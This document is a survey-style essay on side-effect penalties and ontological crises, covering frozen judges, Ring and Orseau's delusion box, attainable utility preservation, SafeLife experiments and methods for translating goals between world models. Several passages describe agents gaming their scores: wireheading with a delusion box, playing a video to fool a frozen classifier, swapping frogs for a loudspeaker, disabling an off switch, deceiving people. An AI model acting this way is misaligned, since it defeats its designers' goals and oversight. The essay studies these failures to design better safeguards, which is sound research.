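The designer could penalize only a decoder's length beyond that of an approved decoder, or apply the penalty once to a decoder that has to work on every pond. A frog recognizer can be reused at other times and in other places, while the XOR trick needs a new key for each new heap of rubble. This seems fairer to a legitimate decoder, but it assumes that somebody has already identified one.

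An agent that plans ahead can also make the wreckage easy to decode. If it piles the rubble only in the garden's gaps, the sensor reads 01001101, and "flip every digit", a rule that takes only a few bits to write, recovers the planting. The rubble is then a record of the garden. A disk full of scans is a better one, and an ordinary file viewer can decode it. A penalty on the decoding rule's length doesn't rule out either record, because the information really is in the physical state.

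In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) rejects the link between short descriptions and reality. Any set of data equals any pattern of the same length plus a remainder, much as the rubble equals the garden XOR the key. Scientists routinely use this freedom. Oceanographers, for example, split one set of sea heights into a bulge from the earth's rotation, hills and valleys from uneven gravity, and smaller effects of tides and winds. McAllister also argues that how much a pattern compresses data depends on the noise around it. The same cause can produce the same pattern amid different noise, and a pattern with no cause behind it may then give the shorter description. He concludes that every pattern has an equal claim to reflect something in the world.

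The point about noise is a fair warning, because a storm that muddied the pond could change which decoder needed the fewest resources without harming any frogs. The conclusion is less of a threat, because McAllister asks which patterns are real and so rules out any criterion that depends on human choices. A designer can accept that the rubble has its own pattern and still choose not to protect it.

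### Admissible descriptions

An agent under pressure to raise its score will tend to find the most flattering description that it is allowed to use. If D is the set of allowed descriptions, its effective score in state s is

M(s) = max over d in D of m(d(s))

When D contains every map, M(s) is the highest value that m can take in every state. Neither the formula for m nor the size of the penalty then affects what the agent preserves. The measure's definition must therefore specify D, and D must be small enough that no description in it gives the wreckage as high a score as the intact structure gets.

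*Computation in Context* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about rocks and programs. Whether a system computes something is a trivial question if its states can be labeled in any way, but not once a labeling scheme is fixed, and there can be good reasons to choose one scheme over another.

The three restrictions exclude the rock, the stones and the key, but they would allow a list of the pond's molecules, which respects causes, uses properties close to those of physics and needs little decoding. Under that description, blending the frogs counts as almost no loss, so D has to exclude some accurate descriptions as well as the absurd ones.

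## Scoring without translation: frozen models, raw observations and abilities

The tightest restriction on descriptions is to allow only one. A designer can save the world model the agent had when it was switched on and keep scoring with it, however much the agent later learns. The score could instead depend on raw sensor data, whose format stays the same when the agent's theories change, or on what the agent is able to do. None of these approaches requires translating an old measure into a new ontology, but they don't all protect the same thing.

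### A frozen judge

Suppose the pond-keeping agent's original model takes images from a camera over the pond and returns a list of frogs by kind. Engineers save a copy of this model and freeze it. The agent then plans with its newest model, which may represent only molecules. For each plan, the new model predicts the images the camera would record, the frozen copy converts those images into a list of frogs, and m converts the list into a score. The two models don't need to share any categories, because only images pass between them.

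The score stays defined because the frozen copy sorts whatever it detects in an image into kinds A, B and C. The copy also scores the baseline, so a discovery about frogs can't change the score by itself. Engineers can test the copy for as long as they like because it doesn't change.

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski describes a related design, in which an agent evaluates plans with its current utility function instead of predicting what that function will report later. The agent gains nothing by planning to rewrite the function, because the current version scores the plan. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process would be enough in the long run, since a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defenses. This is a good reason to also remove the agent's incentive to tamper with the process.

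But a frozen judge can't represent a distinction that its categories lack. Suppose the new model divides kind A into A1 and A2, with two frogs of each, and correctly predicts that building work will kill both A1 frogs. The judge still counts three kinds, so a score based on that count gives no penalty, and the effective number of kinds falls only from 3 to about 2.87. The agent has the information needed to recognize the loss of a whole kind, but the score doesn't use it.

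Some harms also don't show up on camera. If a chemical makes the frogs sterile, this summer's images will still show 12 healthy frogs. Scoring the next 20 years instead of the next month would help here, because the new model would predict images of an empty pond. It would not help with a harm that never changes the images.

An inaccurate model can also cause cruder failures. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and is shot while trying to dry their hair. An agent whose model keeps learning might correct such a mistake before it causes harm, but one with a frozen model will repeat it indefinitely.

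The agent may also learn to fool the model that scores it. Demski imagines training a classifier to recognize successful bridge-building and using it to drive an agent, which then plays a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. The designers can label examples of this trick as failures, but they can't anticipate every trick, especially if the rest of the agent keeps learning while the classifier stays fixed.

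A better planner makes this worse even if the judge rarely errs. Suppose the judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million, and its errors are independent. An agent that considers 1,000 harmful plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding one the judge approves, while an agent that considers 10 million is almost certain to find one.

Demski also discusses freezing the labeled examples instead of the classifier. Whenever the world model changes, the agent trains a new classifier on the new model's account of the original examples. The classifier should then reject a video of a bridge for the right reason, since the model's account of the scene includes a screen and no bridge. But "whatever people labeled as a bridge in training" fits the examples at least as well as "a bridge" does. More examples of the same sort can't separate the two, because people have to label those too. Demski suggests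 asking people about imaginary worlds in which nobody is labeling anything, but this requires explaining the agent's learned model in terms people can understand.

A frozen judge seems most useful while the agent's model is only slightly better than the judge's. It is least reliable for an agent that learns a lot, the kind most likely to have an ontological crisis.

### Scoring the observations themselves

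De Blanc pointed out that an agent could avoid ontological crises if its goal referred only to its percepts, the data from its sensors. The set of possible percept sequences stays the same whatever the agent believes about atoms. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works this way and always tries to maximize the values in its reward channel. For the pond, a designer could score the strength of a microphone signal at the frequencies of the frogs' calls, which does not require a list of frogs.

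De Blanc found the approach unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about changes in the world, and any signal the agent processes is only a proxy for those changes. A loudspeaker could keep the microphone signal strong after all the frogs had died. Percepts also depend on the sensors. De Blanc assumed these were fixed and left open what to do if someone replaces them. A more sensitive microphone would raise the pond's score even if the frogs stayed the same.

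In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau examined what happens when an agent can control its own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and its environment and runs a program the agent writes. The box can replace any observation with another. An agent that maximizes a reward signal will program the box to output the maximum reward, 1, at every step.

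The agent need not be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to having one, and let r̄ be the average reward it would get in a world with a box if it didn't use it. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P. Not using it gives at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), even if a world without a box would provide the full reward of 1. The agent therefore uses the box once

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

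For an agent that would otherwise average 0.5, this means using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that it has one.

Two other kinds of agent do the same. One with a goal defined over its observations feeds itself the shortest sequence that counts as success, and one rewarded for correct predictions feeds itself something easy to predict. An agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the outside environment from invented data. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs, and that seeking knowledge is too specialized a goal for most designers' purposes. It would also be a poor goal for an agent protecting a pond, since the agent might dissect the frogs to learn about them.

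Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the best reward-maximizing agent behaved exactly like one whose only aim was to keep its program intact. A pond-keeping agent of this kind would protect its computer and its box, but would protect the frogs only if they helped it survive.

With a preservation term, the agent doesn't need to report a perfect score. It can replay last year's recordings to keep the score at the baseline and still get its 10 for draining the pond. Hibbard proposes scoring the agent's learned model instead. This would remove the incentive to replay recordings, but the score would again depend on an ontology. Hibbard accepts that nobody could write such a goal for a completely unknown environment, but thinks designers know enough about the physical world to specify what they care about with text, images or other material.

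### Preserving abilities

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) scores what the agent can achieve instead of what exists. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) assume that designers will make mistakes in a reward function and want to correct them later. If a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment, the correction comes too late. A robot that stays able to pursue many goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody yet knows what it is.

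The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent's full reward is

R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

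R is the reward for the main task. Dividing by the total under inaction stops the size of the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. For the construction agent at the pond, the values might be:

| Auxiliary goal | Q if it does nothing | Q if it drains the pond | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record frog calls | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Collect water samples | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Drive across the site | 6 | 9 | 3 |

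The penalty is 17 and the total under inaction is 20, so the scaled penalty is 17/20 = 0.85. With λ = 20, draining the pond for a task reward of 10 gives a net reward of 10 − 20 × 0.85 = −7.

The agent has become better at driving across the site, and this improvement adds to the penalty. Turner and colleagues penalize gains because of cases like shutdown. If someone is about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch greatly increases what the agent can achieve, and a penalty only on losses would not discourage this.

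Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, using auxiliary goals that gave each state a random reward between 0 and 1. In one of these worlds, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. A version that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model behaved as intended in all five worlds, while relative reachability did so in three. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference to AUP's baseline and its penalty on gains, and expect that relative reachability would also have passed every test if it had used both. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for scoring abilities instead of reachable states. The random goals also depended on the experimenters' list of states, so these tests couldn't show what would happen under a different description.

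### Turner's argument that impact does not depend on ontology

Turner had earlier proposed that an impact measure should be "ontology-invariant", meaning it should give roughly the same result however the agent represents the world. TurnTrout (2019) argues in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that people's own sense of impact works in much the same way because it tracks their ability to get what they want.

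In one of Turner's thought experiments, you receive a $20,000 bonus, first with no idea what anything is made of but still able to go about your day, and then with your usual knowledge of physics. Turner predicts that the bonus will feel equally important in both cases. In another thought experiment, something rearranges stars that nobody can ever reach. The state of the universe changes enormously, but the change doesn't seem like a big deal because it makes no difference to what anyone can do. Turner concludes that impact happens to agents, not to the world itself.

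A legal example that Kaj Sotala gave in a comment on TurnTrout's post fits this view. American law once held that landowners controlled everything above their land to an indefinite height. After airplanes were invented, this rule would have exposed every transcontinental flight to countless trespass suits. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that people revised the concept of ownership by considering what they wanted from it. TurnTrout liked the idea but asked how this could work when the core values themselves had become undefined.

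The bonus is a favorable example because money buys the same things whatever it is made of. The result is different for a conservationist who wants to save every kind of frog. The deaths of the two A1 frogs seem like a modest loss until someone divides kind A, and then they mean that a whole kind has gone. The conservationist's sense of impact changes because the new ontology changes what the goal refers to. Turner accepts a limit of this sort, noting that an ontology must let you represent what you care about and can't treat everything as a single state.

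AUP with random goals isn't invariant either. Suppose the description records only which kinds of frog are present, each random goal gives every such state a random reward between 0 and 1, and only the next step counts. If the agent kills both A1 frogs, kinds A, B and C are still present under the old description, so the state hasn't changed and the penalty is zero. Under the new description, the pond is now in a different state with its own random rewards. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average, so each auxiliary goal adds about 1/3 to the penalty before scaling. If the description lists molecules, most random goals will reward particular arrangements of air and water, and wading through the pond may be penalized as much as draining it.

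A designer could define the auxiliary goals over observations instead, perhaps by giving random weights to the pixels in a camera image. This removes the need for the list of states but brings back the delusion box problem. An agent that already controls its camera input can produce any image with or without a pond, so draining the pond hardly affects its abilities and incurs almost no penalty. AUP would at least discourage the agent from acquiring that control, because doing so would greatly increase its abilities.

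John Wentworth raised a deeper objection in the same discussion. A person's utility depends on variables in their world model, which need not correspond to anything real. Some people believe in ghosts and care whether the ghosts are happy. If an AI system tries to preserve people's ability to reach states they *expect* to be good, it can succeed by deceiving them about the ghosts. It is unclear what it would mean to preserve their ability to make the ghosts actually happy. Turner agreed that the formal theory wasn't ready to serve as an explicit objective. He added that a system with that objective might distract a driver who was about to notice a cliff, since noticing it would lower the driver's estimate of what was attainable. AUP is meant to avoid this by penalizing the agent for large changes in its own abilities. That is a reasonable fallback, but it means the argument about people's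 sense of impact supports the method only indirectly.

### The SafeLife experiments

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife, whose levels have billions of possible states. Giving each state its own random reward was impractical, so they built an auxiliary reward from a learned encoding. They first collected images of the game while the agent acted at random for 100,000 steps. They then trained a neural network to compress each image into a single number from which it could roughly reconstruct the image, and used that number as the auxiliary reward.

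Over the next million steps, a second network learned how much of this reward the agent could obtain after each action. The experimenters then froze both networks and trained the agent on its main task with the AUP penalty for another 3.9 million steps. The penalty therefore depended on a single-number description that the system had learned itself, and nobody had chosen what that number represented.

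In a comparison version, a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image replaced the learned encoder. Side effects were disturbances to green patterns that the task reward ignored. The percentages below compare each agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, learned encoder | Reward, learned encoder | Side effects, random sum |
|---|---|---|---|
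| Build patterns in simple levels | 28% | Higher | Slightly reduced |
| Remove red patterns | About 75% | About the same | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green ones | 63% | Lower | Slightly worse than with the encoder |
| Build patterns near random spawners | 39% | 111% | 52% |

This was good evidence that AUP could reduce side effects without a list of things to protect, but it also showed that the encoding mattered. With the same levels and game rules, changing how the program turned an image into a number raised side effects near the spawners from 39% to 52%. In the simple levels, most of the benefit disappeared with the random sum.

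In most conditions, agents whose encoders kept more numbers caused more side effects, perhaps because the resulting rewards were harder to learn. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked less well than using one, which surprised the team because more had helped in the earlier grid worlds. When the experimenters varied the encoder's size and the number of levels, every AUP version caused fewer side effects than the agent with no penalty. They tested agents on their training levels, except in a condition where every episode had a new level.

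A cruder penalty, on any cell that differed from its starting state, led to fewer side effects than AUP in two of the tasks without spawners. This is unsurprising, because when nothing else in a level moves, that penalty is nearly the same as the experimenters' own score. Near the spawners, agents with this penalty usually earned no reward. AUP's advantage was that it could tolerate easily reversed changes, such as moving a crate.

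Later work has extended the idea in several ways. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), places AUP within a broader study of how to keep agents from seeking power. In 2026, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* kept the form of the penalty but replaced the auxiliary abilities with arbitrary scoring functions, which can include the judgments of smaller models. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* lets the agent pursue its own objective only within a limit on harm to others. It also examines when such protection survives changes in how a system has learned to represent it, which the SafeLife experiments did not test because they kept the encoder fixed.

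### Structures that no ability depends on

Suppose a species of blind fish lives in a sealed underground lake that neither people nor the agent will ever reach, and waste from a mine is about to poison the lake. Losing the fish would not affect the agent's ability to do anything else, so AUP would assign almost no penalty. But Vidal and Delahaye want to preserve organized complexity for its own sake, and by that standard a measure should protect the fish.

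Scoring abilities instead of structure therefore changes what the measure aims to preserve. This suits a designer who values a pond for clean water or research, since those uses depend on the pond. But it may not suit someone who values the frogs themselves, because an agent could preserve its ability to record frog calls by installing a loudspeaker that plays them.

Turner's theory can account for a person who cares about fish they will never see, because poisoning the lake makes the outcome they want unattainable. The method could account for this too if the designer added "living fish in the lake" to the auxiliary goals. But the agent has to find fish in its world model to compute that goal's Q-value, so if a new model describes the lake only in molecules, someone will have to translate the goal.

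## Translating the old measure into the new model

An agent whose new model describes a pond only in molecules can still use a measure written for frogs if something converts the new description into the old one. Let φ be a map that takes a state of the new model and returns the corresponding state of the old one. The agent then scores a new state by

m(φ(new state))

The designer's formula m stays the same and only its input changes. A frozen judge works similarly through predicted camera images, but φ connects the models' internal states directly.

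If the new model splits kind A into A1 and A2, φ merges them again. An unchanged pond therefore gets the same score under both models, which is what TurnTrout wanted for whitelists. But as with a frozen judge, the death of every A1 frog doesn't count as the loss of a kind.

Sometimes the new model lacks the information needed to recover the old description. In the model that grouped frogs by where they feed, the open-water group contained two frogs of kind A, one of B and one of C. If φ is given only that a frog feeds in open water, the best it can return is a probability of 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and C.

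### De Blanc's method

De Blanc proposed a way to find φ automatically for finite-state models, which have a limited number of hidden states. At each step, the agent observes a symbol that depends on the current state.

Such a model consists of a few tables of probabilities. For each action x, entry (i, j) of the transition matrix Tˣ is the probability that x takes the world from state j to state i. Entry (k, j) of the output matrix A is the probability of observing symbol k in state j. The old model has matrices T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁. Both models must use the same actions and symbols.

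De Blanc wanted φ to depend on how the models behave rather than on the names of their states. If the models differ only in those names, φ should match every state with its exact counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close to doing so. De Blanc expected two models of the same reality to resemble each other because both resemble that reality.

The method looks for φ together with a second map, ψ, which goes from old states to new ones and need not be an exact inverse. It chooses the pair that minimizes

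Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts outcomes that follow another:

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero if q equals p and infinite if q rules out something that can happen. For matrices, the method adds up the divergences of the columns.

The product ψT₀ˣφ converts a new state into an old one, uses the old model to predict the effect of action x, and converts the result back. The first sum is small if this result agrees with the new model's prediction. The term with A₁ and A₀φ measures whether a new state and its old counterpart lead to the same observations. The other two terms make the same comparisons in the opposite direction.

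### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

A program started from random maps and made small improvements until it could find no more. It settled on different solutions in different runs, and the best of ten gave this φ:

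| New square | Old left end | Old second | Old third | Old right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The middle square has no counterpart in the old model, so φ divides it almost equally between the two inner squares of that model. The old goal was worth 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. After translation, it is still worth 1 at the right end and 0 on the other four squares, as most people would expect.

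The fit is imperfect. If the agent moves right from the middle square, the new model puts it on the fourth square with certainty, but going through the old model gives that square a probability of only about 0.36. This column alone adds −ln 0.36, or about 1.02, to the total divergence. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the old model and back nearly recovers it, but the middle square returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276. The agent can tolerate this error because it plans with the new model and needs only φ to compute the score.

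The goal was also easy to translate, because the agent can see when it is at the right end. If the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the translated goal would assign a value of 1 to the second square in the new model and 0.503 to the middle one. Whether the middle square should be worth about half as much depends on why anyone wanted the agent on the second square.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. A model with 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million states, so a φ between two such models has about a trillion entries.

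Researchers now fit simpler maps between trained networks. *Social-JEPA* (2026) uses a single matrix W to relate the internal states of two independently trained world models, z₂ ≈ Wz₁. A probe that computes a · z₁ in one model then becomes a · (W⁻¹z₂) in the other, with no further training. This is m(φ(new state)), with the probe as m and W⁻¹ as φ. The transfer can fail if W doesn't fit new inputs, if inverting W magnifies small errors, or if the probe depends on something that a linear map doesn't preserve. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that under certain conditions a linear probe for a concept in one model has an exact counterpart in another.

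### Average scores and scores of averages

In the corridor, the agent can multiply the value of each old state by its probability and add up the results. With a structure measure, it can also average the descriptions first and then score the average. The two calculations can give very different answers.

Suppose an agent kills 11 of the 12 frogs in the pond and leaves one that feeds in open water. The pond then has one kind of frog, whichever kind that is, so the average score is 1. But the average description is half a frog of kind A and a quarter of a frog each of B and C. Its entropy is about 1.04, so its effective number of kinds is about 2.83. With a baseline of 3 and λ = 5, the penalty is 10 using the average score and less than 1 using the score of the average description.

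The error can also go the other way. Let m be 1 if the pond has at least ten frogs and 0 otherwise, and suppose φ gives probability 1/2 each to 16 frogs and to no frogs. The average score is 0.5, but the average pond has eight frogs and scores 0.

The average score is the right choice if the probabilities express uncertainty about which old state the world is in. But to compute it, the agent needs probabilities for whole ponds, not just for single frogs. When two open-water frogs survive, the average number of kinds is about 1.6 if their kinds are independent and 1 if frogs always feed with their own kind. A map that translates each frog separately can't distinguish these cases.

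The probabilities may also reflect a gap in the old model rather than uncertainty. An agent on the middle square of the corridor knows exactly where it is, but the old model has no such square. Similarly, averaging would treat a newly discovered hybrid of A and B as an unidentified frog that is either A or B, but a conservationist might regard it as a third kind or as not worth counting.

### Decoys that fit as well as frogs

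De Blanc's method chooses φ using only the models' predictions, without considering the designer's goal. It can therefore give a decoy the same value as the protected thing if the two behave alike.

Suppose the old model of a pond has two states, "frogs" and "no frogs", and the agent hears calls in the first and silence in the second. The agent can wait, which changes nothing, or drain the pond, which stops any calls. The new model adds a third state, with no frogs but a loudspeaker playing recorded calls. A float switch turns the loudspeaker off if the agent drains the pond. The total divergence is lowest when φ maps both the real frogs and the loudspeaker to the old state "frogs", and ψ maps "frogs" to each of them with probability 1/2. An agent that replaced the frogs with the loudspeaker would keep its full score.

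A new model that only had to predict calls would not need to separate these states. It might still separate them if they differed slightly, for example if the frogs were silent one night in a hundred and the loudspeaker never was. This would hardly affect φ, since the loudspeaker would still be far more like "frogs" than like "no frogs".

A large difference doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose the agent can also release a heron, which eats the frogs but ignores the loudspeaker. The old model now predicts the loudspeaker's behavior badly, but it still has no better counterpart for a state in which the agent hears calls. The method has to give every new state some old counterpart, however poor. The mismatch appears only as a larger divergence, so a designer should check the remaining divergence for each new state before trusting that state's score.

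Maps between trained networks have the same weakness. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits its maps between language models without the texts that define the concepts. A transferred probe can therefore work only to the extent that the map happens to match the two models' directions for the concept. Including labeled decoys when fitting φ should help, but only with decoys that someone has thought of.

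### Matching a specification to the model

In Hibbard's model-based utility functions, an algorithm matches the designer's specification directly to a structure in the learned model, so no old model is needed. If the learned model changes, the algorithm can search again, so the score may then be based on a different structure.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the world has three yes-or-no variables, and the agent can observe two of them. It scores 1 whenever its action matches "the environment variable that is not observed". The two visible variables usually repeat a cycle of seven steps. Two variables have only four combinations, so the agent has to add a hidden third variable to predict the cycle. A short program tried 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rule reproduced the cycle. The quoted phrase then refers to the hidden variable, even though nobody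 told the agent that it existed.

The match is unambiguous because there is exactly one hidden variable. If a better model had two hidden variables, the same description would fit both. Hibbard assumes that a matching algorithm exists and doesn't discuss how it would work. The example is a calculation on paper, not a trial with a trained network.

A trained network may have no clearly defined states to match. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) points out that systems such as Dreamer, which plans by predicting the future in a compact latent state, need not learn states with explicit causal or semantic meaning. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, expects advanced agents to learn models that people can't understand, which would make it hard to check a match by inspection.

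Matching can work in simple networks. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) trained a network on artificial data generated from two concepts and some irrelevant factors. The network's internal state had two blocks of two numbers each, and labeled examples were enough to identify which block represented which concept. The result is encouraging, but the task was easy because the network's design left only two blocks to choose between.

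### Rescuing the utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's principle that if X turns out to consist of Y, then Y should by default take over X's role in an agent's values. The main example is a species that values warmth and learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Under the principle, the species should value the moving particles, because they are what warmth was all along, rather than conclude that warmth never existed and that nothing is worth heating.

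An agent that stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as one that cared about moving particles, so requiring consistency doesn't rule out either one. Similarly, a pond-keeping agent that discovers molecules won't necessarily carry its concern for frogs into the new model just because it reasons well, so designers have to build in that default.

The principle also allows for mistakes in the old theory. Suppose people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and decided that they valued caloric. Arbital suggests that, on learning there was no such fluid, they would do better to return to their original feeling about warmth and start again from there than to look for the closest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity. For the pond, this could mean going back to the reasons for protecting frogs if the division into kinds A, B and C turned out to be wrong.

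De Blanc's method has no such option, since it always picks the closest match to the old model. It might still do well with caloric, because it compares behavior. Disordered motion spreads from hot things to cold ones much as caloric was supposed to, and electricity doesn't. But if the designers had valued the frogs for a reason that the old model never represented, comparing the models' predictions wouldn't recover it.

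The principle is a recommendation, not an algorithm, so an experiment could test only a particular method of carrying it out. It also leaves open which Y should inherit the value. Arbital's example is a sock, which is just threads woven into a certain shape. Unraveling it keeps every thread but loses the shape. If "the molecules" inherit the value of the frogs, the blended frogs in a cold jar are as valuable as living ones, so the arrangement has to be part of Y. The discovery may also split the old category, as it would if people had treated the heat of fires and the "heat" of chili peppers as the same thing. By default, both would keep their value, but according to Arbital, people might reasonably change their minds about one of them.

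### Requiring interventions to agree

Causal abstraction sets a stricter test for φ. It compares what the two models predict when someone reaches in and changes a variable:

φ(new model's result after I) = old model's result after ω(I)

Here I is an intervention in the new model and ω(I) is its translation into the old one. Intervening in the new model and then translating the result should give the same outcome as translating first and then intervening in the old model. If someone removes the molecules that make up the A frogs, φ should return a pond without kind A, with the effects on insects and herons that the old model predicts. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) applies this test to the behavior of trained agents.

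De Blanc's method also compares the effects of actions, but only the agent's own, and it accepts the best match available. An exact causal abstraction fails if even one intervention gives the wrong result. The loudspeaker would therefore pass if the only interventions were waiting and draining, but fail if they included releasing a heron. Zaghw and colleagues note that states with the same higher-level value can't be told apart at that level, so bringing about that value requires a further rule for choosing among them. In their experiment, they chose the state that required the smallest change. An agent maximizing its reward would choose the state that was easiest to bring about, which might be the loudspeaker.

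They also proved which changes of model are safe for every measure of this kind. A new model may rearrange the numbers inside each block, or move the blocks to other positions, if the designer updates the record of which block represents which concept. Any other reversible change breaks at least one abstraction, though a given abstraction may survive.

In the wetland with "matching" variables, suppose the old variables are "frogs present" and "reeds present", and the new ones are "frogs and reeds differ" and "reeds present". In the old model, removing the frogs meant setting "frogs present" to "no". In the new model, it means setting "frogs and reeds differ" to the value of "reeds present". The problem is that what the agent must do to one variable now depends on the other.

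In the same study, the team separately trained ten more networks and kept the four that could reconstruct their input accurately. It then translated changes to a concept from the original network into each of these four, using maps fitted on examples that both the original and the new network had processed. The error was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.007 in the original network. Interventions can therefore transfer between networks, at least when the network's design suits the data and networks that reconstruct their input poorly are excluded.

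Researchers often test a supposed internal variable in a large language model by swapping its value between two inputs. To compute 27 + 64, a model may represent that it has to carry a one. If researchers replace this part of its internal state with the corresponding part from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, the answer should change from 91 to 81.

A flexible enough map can pass this test without capturing any real structure. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. They also matched untrained language models to an algorithm for working out who receives an object in a sentence. The match was 100% accurate, although the models couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model.

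Restricting φ to linear maps is sensible, but it doesn't remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear map that made a language model appear to follow a nonsensical rule, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one. The map joined two unrelated directions in the model's internal state, one that distinguished the subjects' gender and one that controlled the verb.

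The same thing happened with a plausible rule, carrying the one in addition. A linear map found what looked like the carried one in Llama 3.1 8B, and swapping its value changed the answers as expected. But deleting that part of the model's state reduced its accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model could evidently add without it. A designer who finds a "frog" variable in a new model should therefore delete it as well as change it, and see whether the model's predictions about frogs get worse. Even this test is not conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

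*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) shows that an abstraction can meet the standard definition and still be wrong about interventions, even when the original model is right about them.

When a world model predicts future states, a φ that works on the current state may fail on later ones. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, studied a network that predicts the motion of two objects from an internal state of 192 numbers. They changed an object's velocity by adjusting the state along four directions. After one predicted step, only 0.8% to 13.7% of the resulting change lay along those directions. When they let the four directions move with the network's dynamics, the directions captured 87% to 97% of the change. A φ that read velocity from the original directions would therefore miss most of the change one step later. Because a preservation term scores predicted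 futures, designers need to test φ on states far into a plan as well as on the state the agent has just observed.

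## Variables that every adequate model must determine

A designer can fit a map φ between two models and measure how well it works, but a good fit doesn't explain why a faithful map should exist. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that such a map must exist for certain hidden variables, called natural latents. If a structure measure depends only on natural latents, any new model that meets the theorem's conditions has enough information to compute the measure.

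The theorem came out of work on the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth usually uses "abstraction" to mean summarizing the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are such summaries, and that many different kinds of mind converge on roughly the same ones. The hypothesis is empirical, and the theorem holds whether or not it is true.

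### Same predictions, different hidden variables

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, have each learned a probabilistic model of the same pond. They give the same probabilities to everything they might observe but explain their observations with different hidden variables, or latents. (The word has a broader meaning here than it has for sparse autoencoders.) In Alice's model, every frog belongs to kind A, B or C, while Bob's model may contain only molecules. Models can differ this much and still make identical predictions. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) warn in *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* that data do not uniquely determine the hidden representations these neural networks learn.

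Wentworth and Lorell divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. For a single frog, let X₁ be its call and X₂ its skin color. Each kind of frog has its own call and color, and within a kind, small differences in call are unrelated to small differences in color. The frog's kind, Λ, then satisfies two conditions.

Mediation requires the two parts to be independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

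Someone who already knows a frog's kind learns nothing more about its color by hearing it call. Redundancy requires that either part alone is enough to work out Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

H(Λ | X₁) is the average entropy of Λ, in bits, that remains after someone observes X₁. A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

Real variables satisfy these conditions only approximately. The redundancy error is the larger of the two entropies above. The mediation error is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the number of bits of information that one part still provides about the other once Λ is known. It equals H(X₁ | Λ) + H(X₂ | Λ) − H(X₁, X₂ | Λ).

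*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* sums up the conditions by saying that the variable must capture all and only the information that the parts share. A constant satisfies redundancy, since anyone can work it out from anything, but it fails mediation whenever the parts are related. A complete record of the frog satisfies mediation but fails redundancy, because nobody can work out a frog's exact color from its call.

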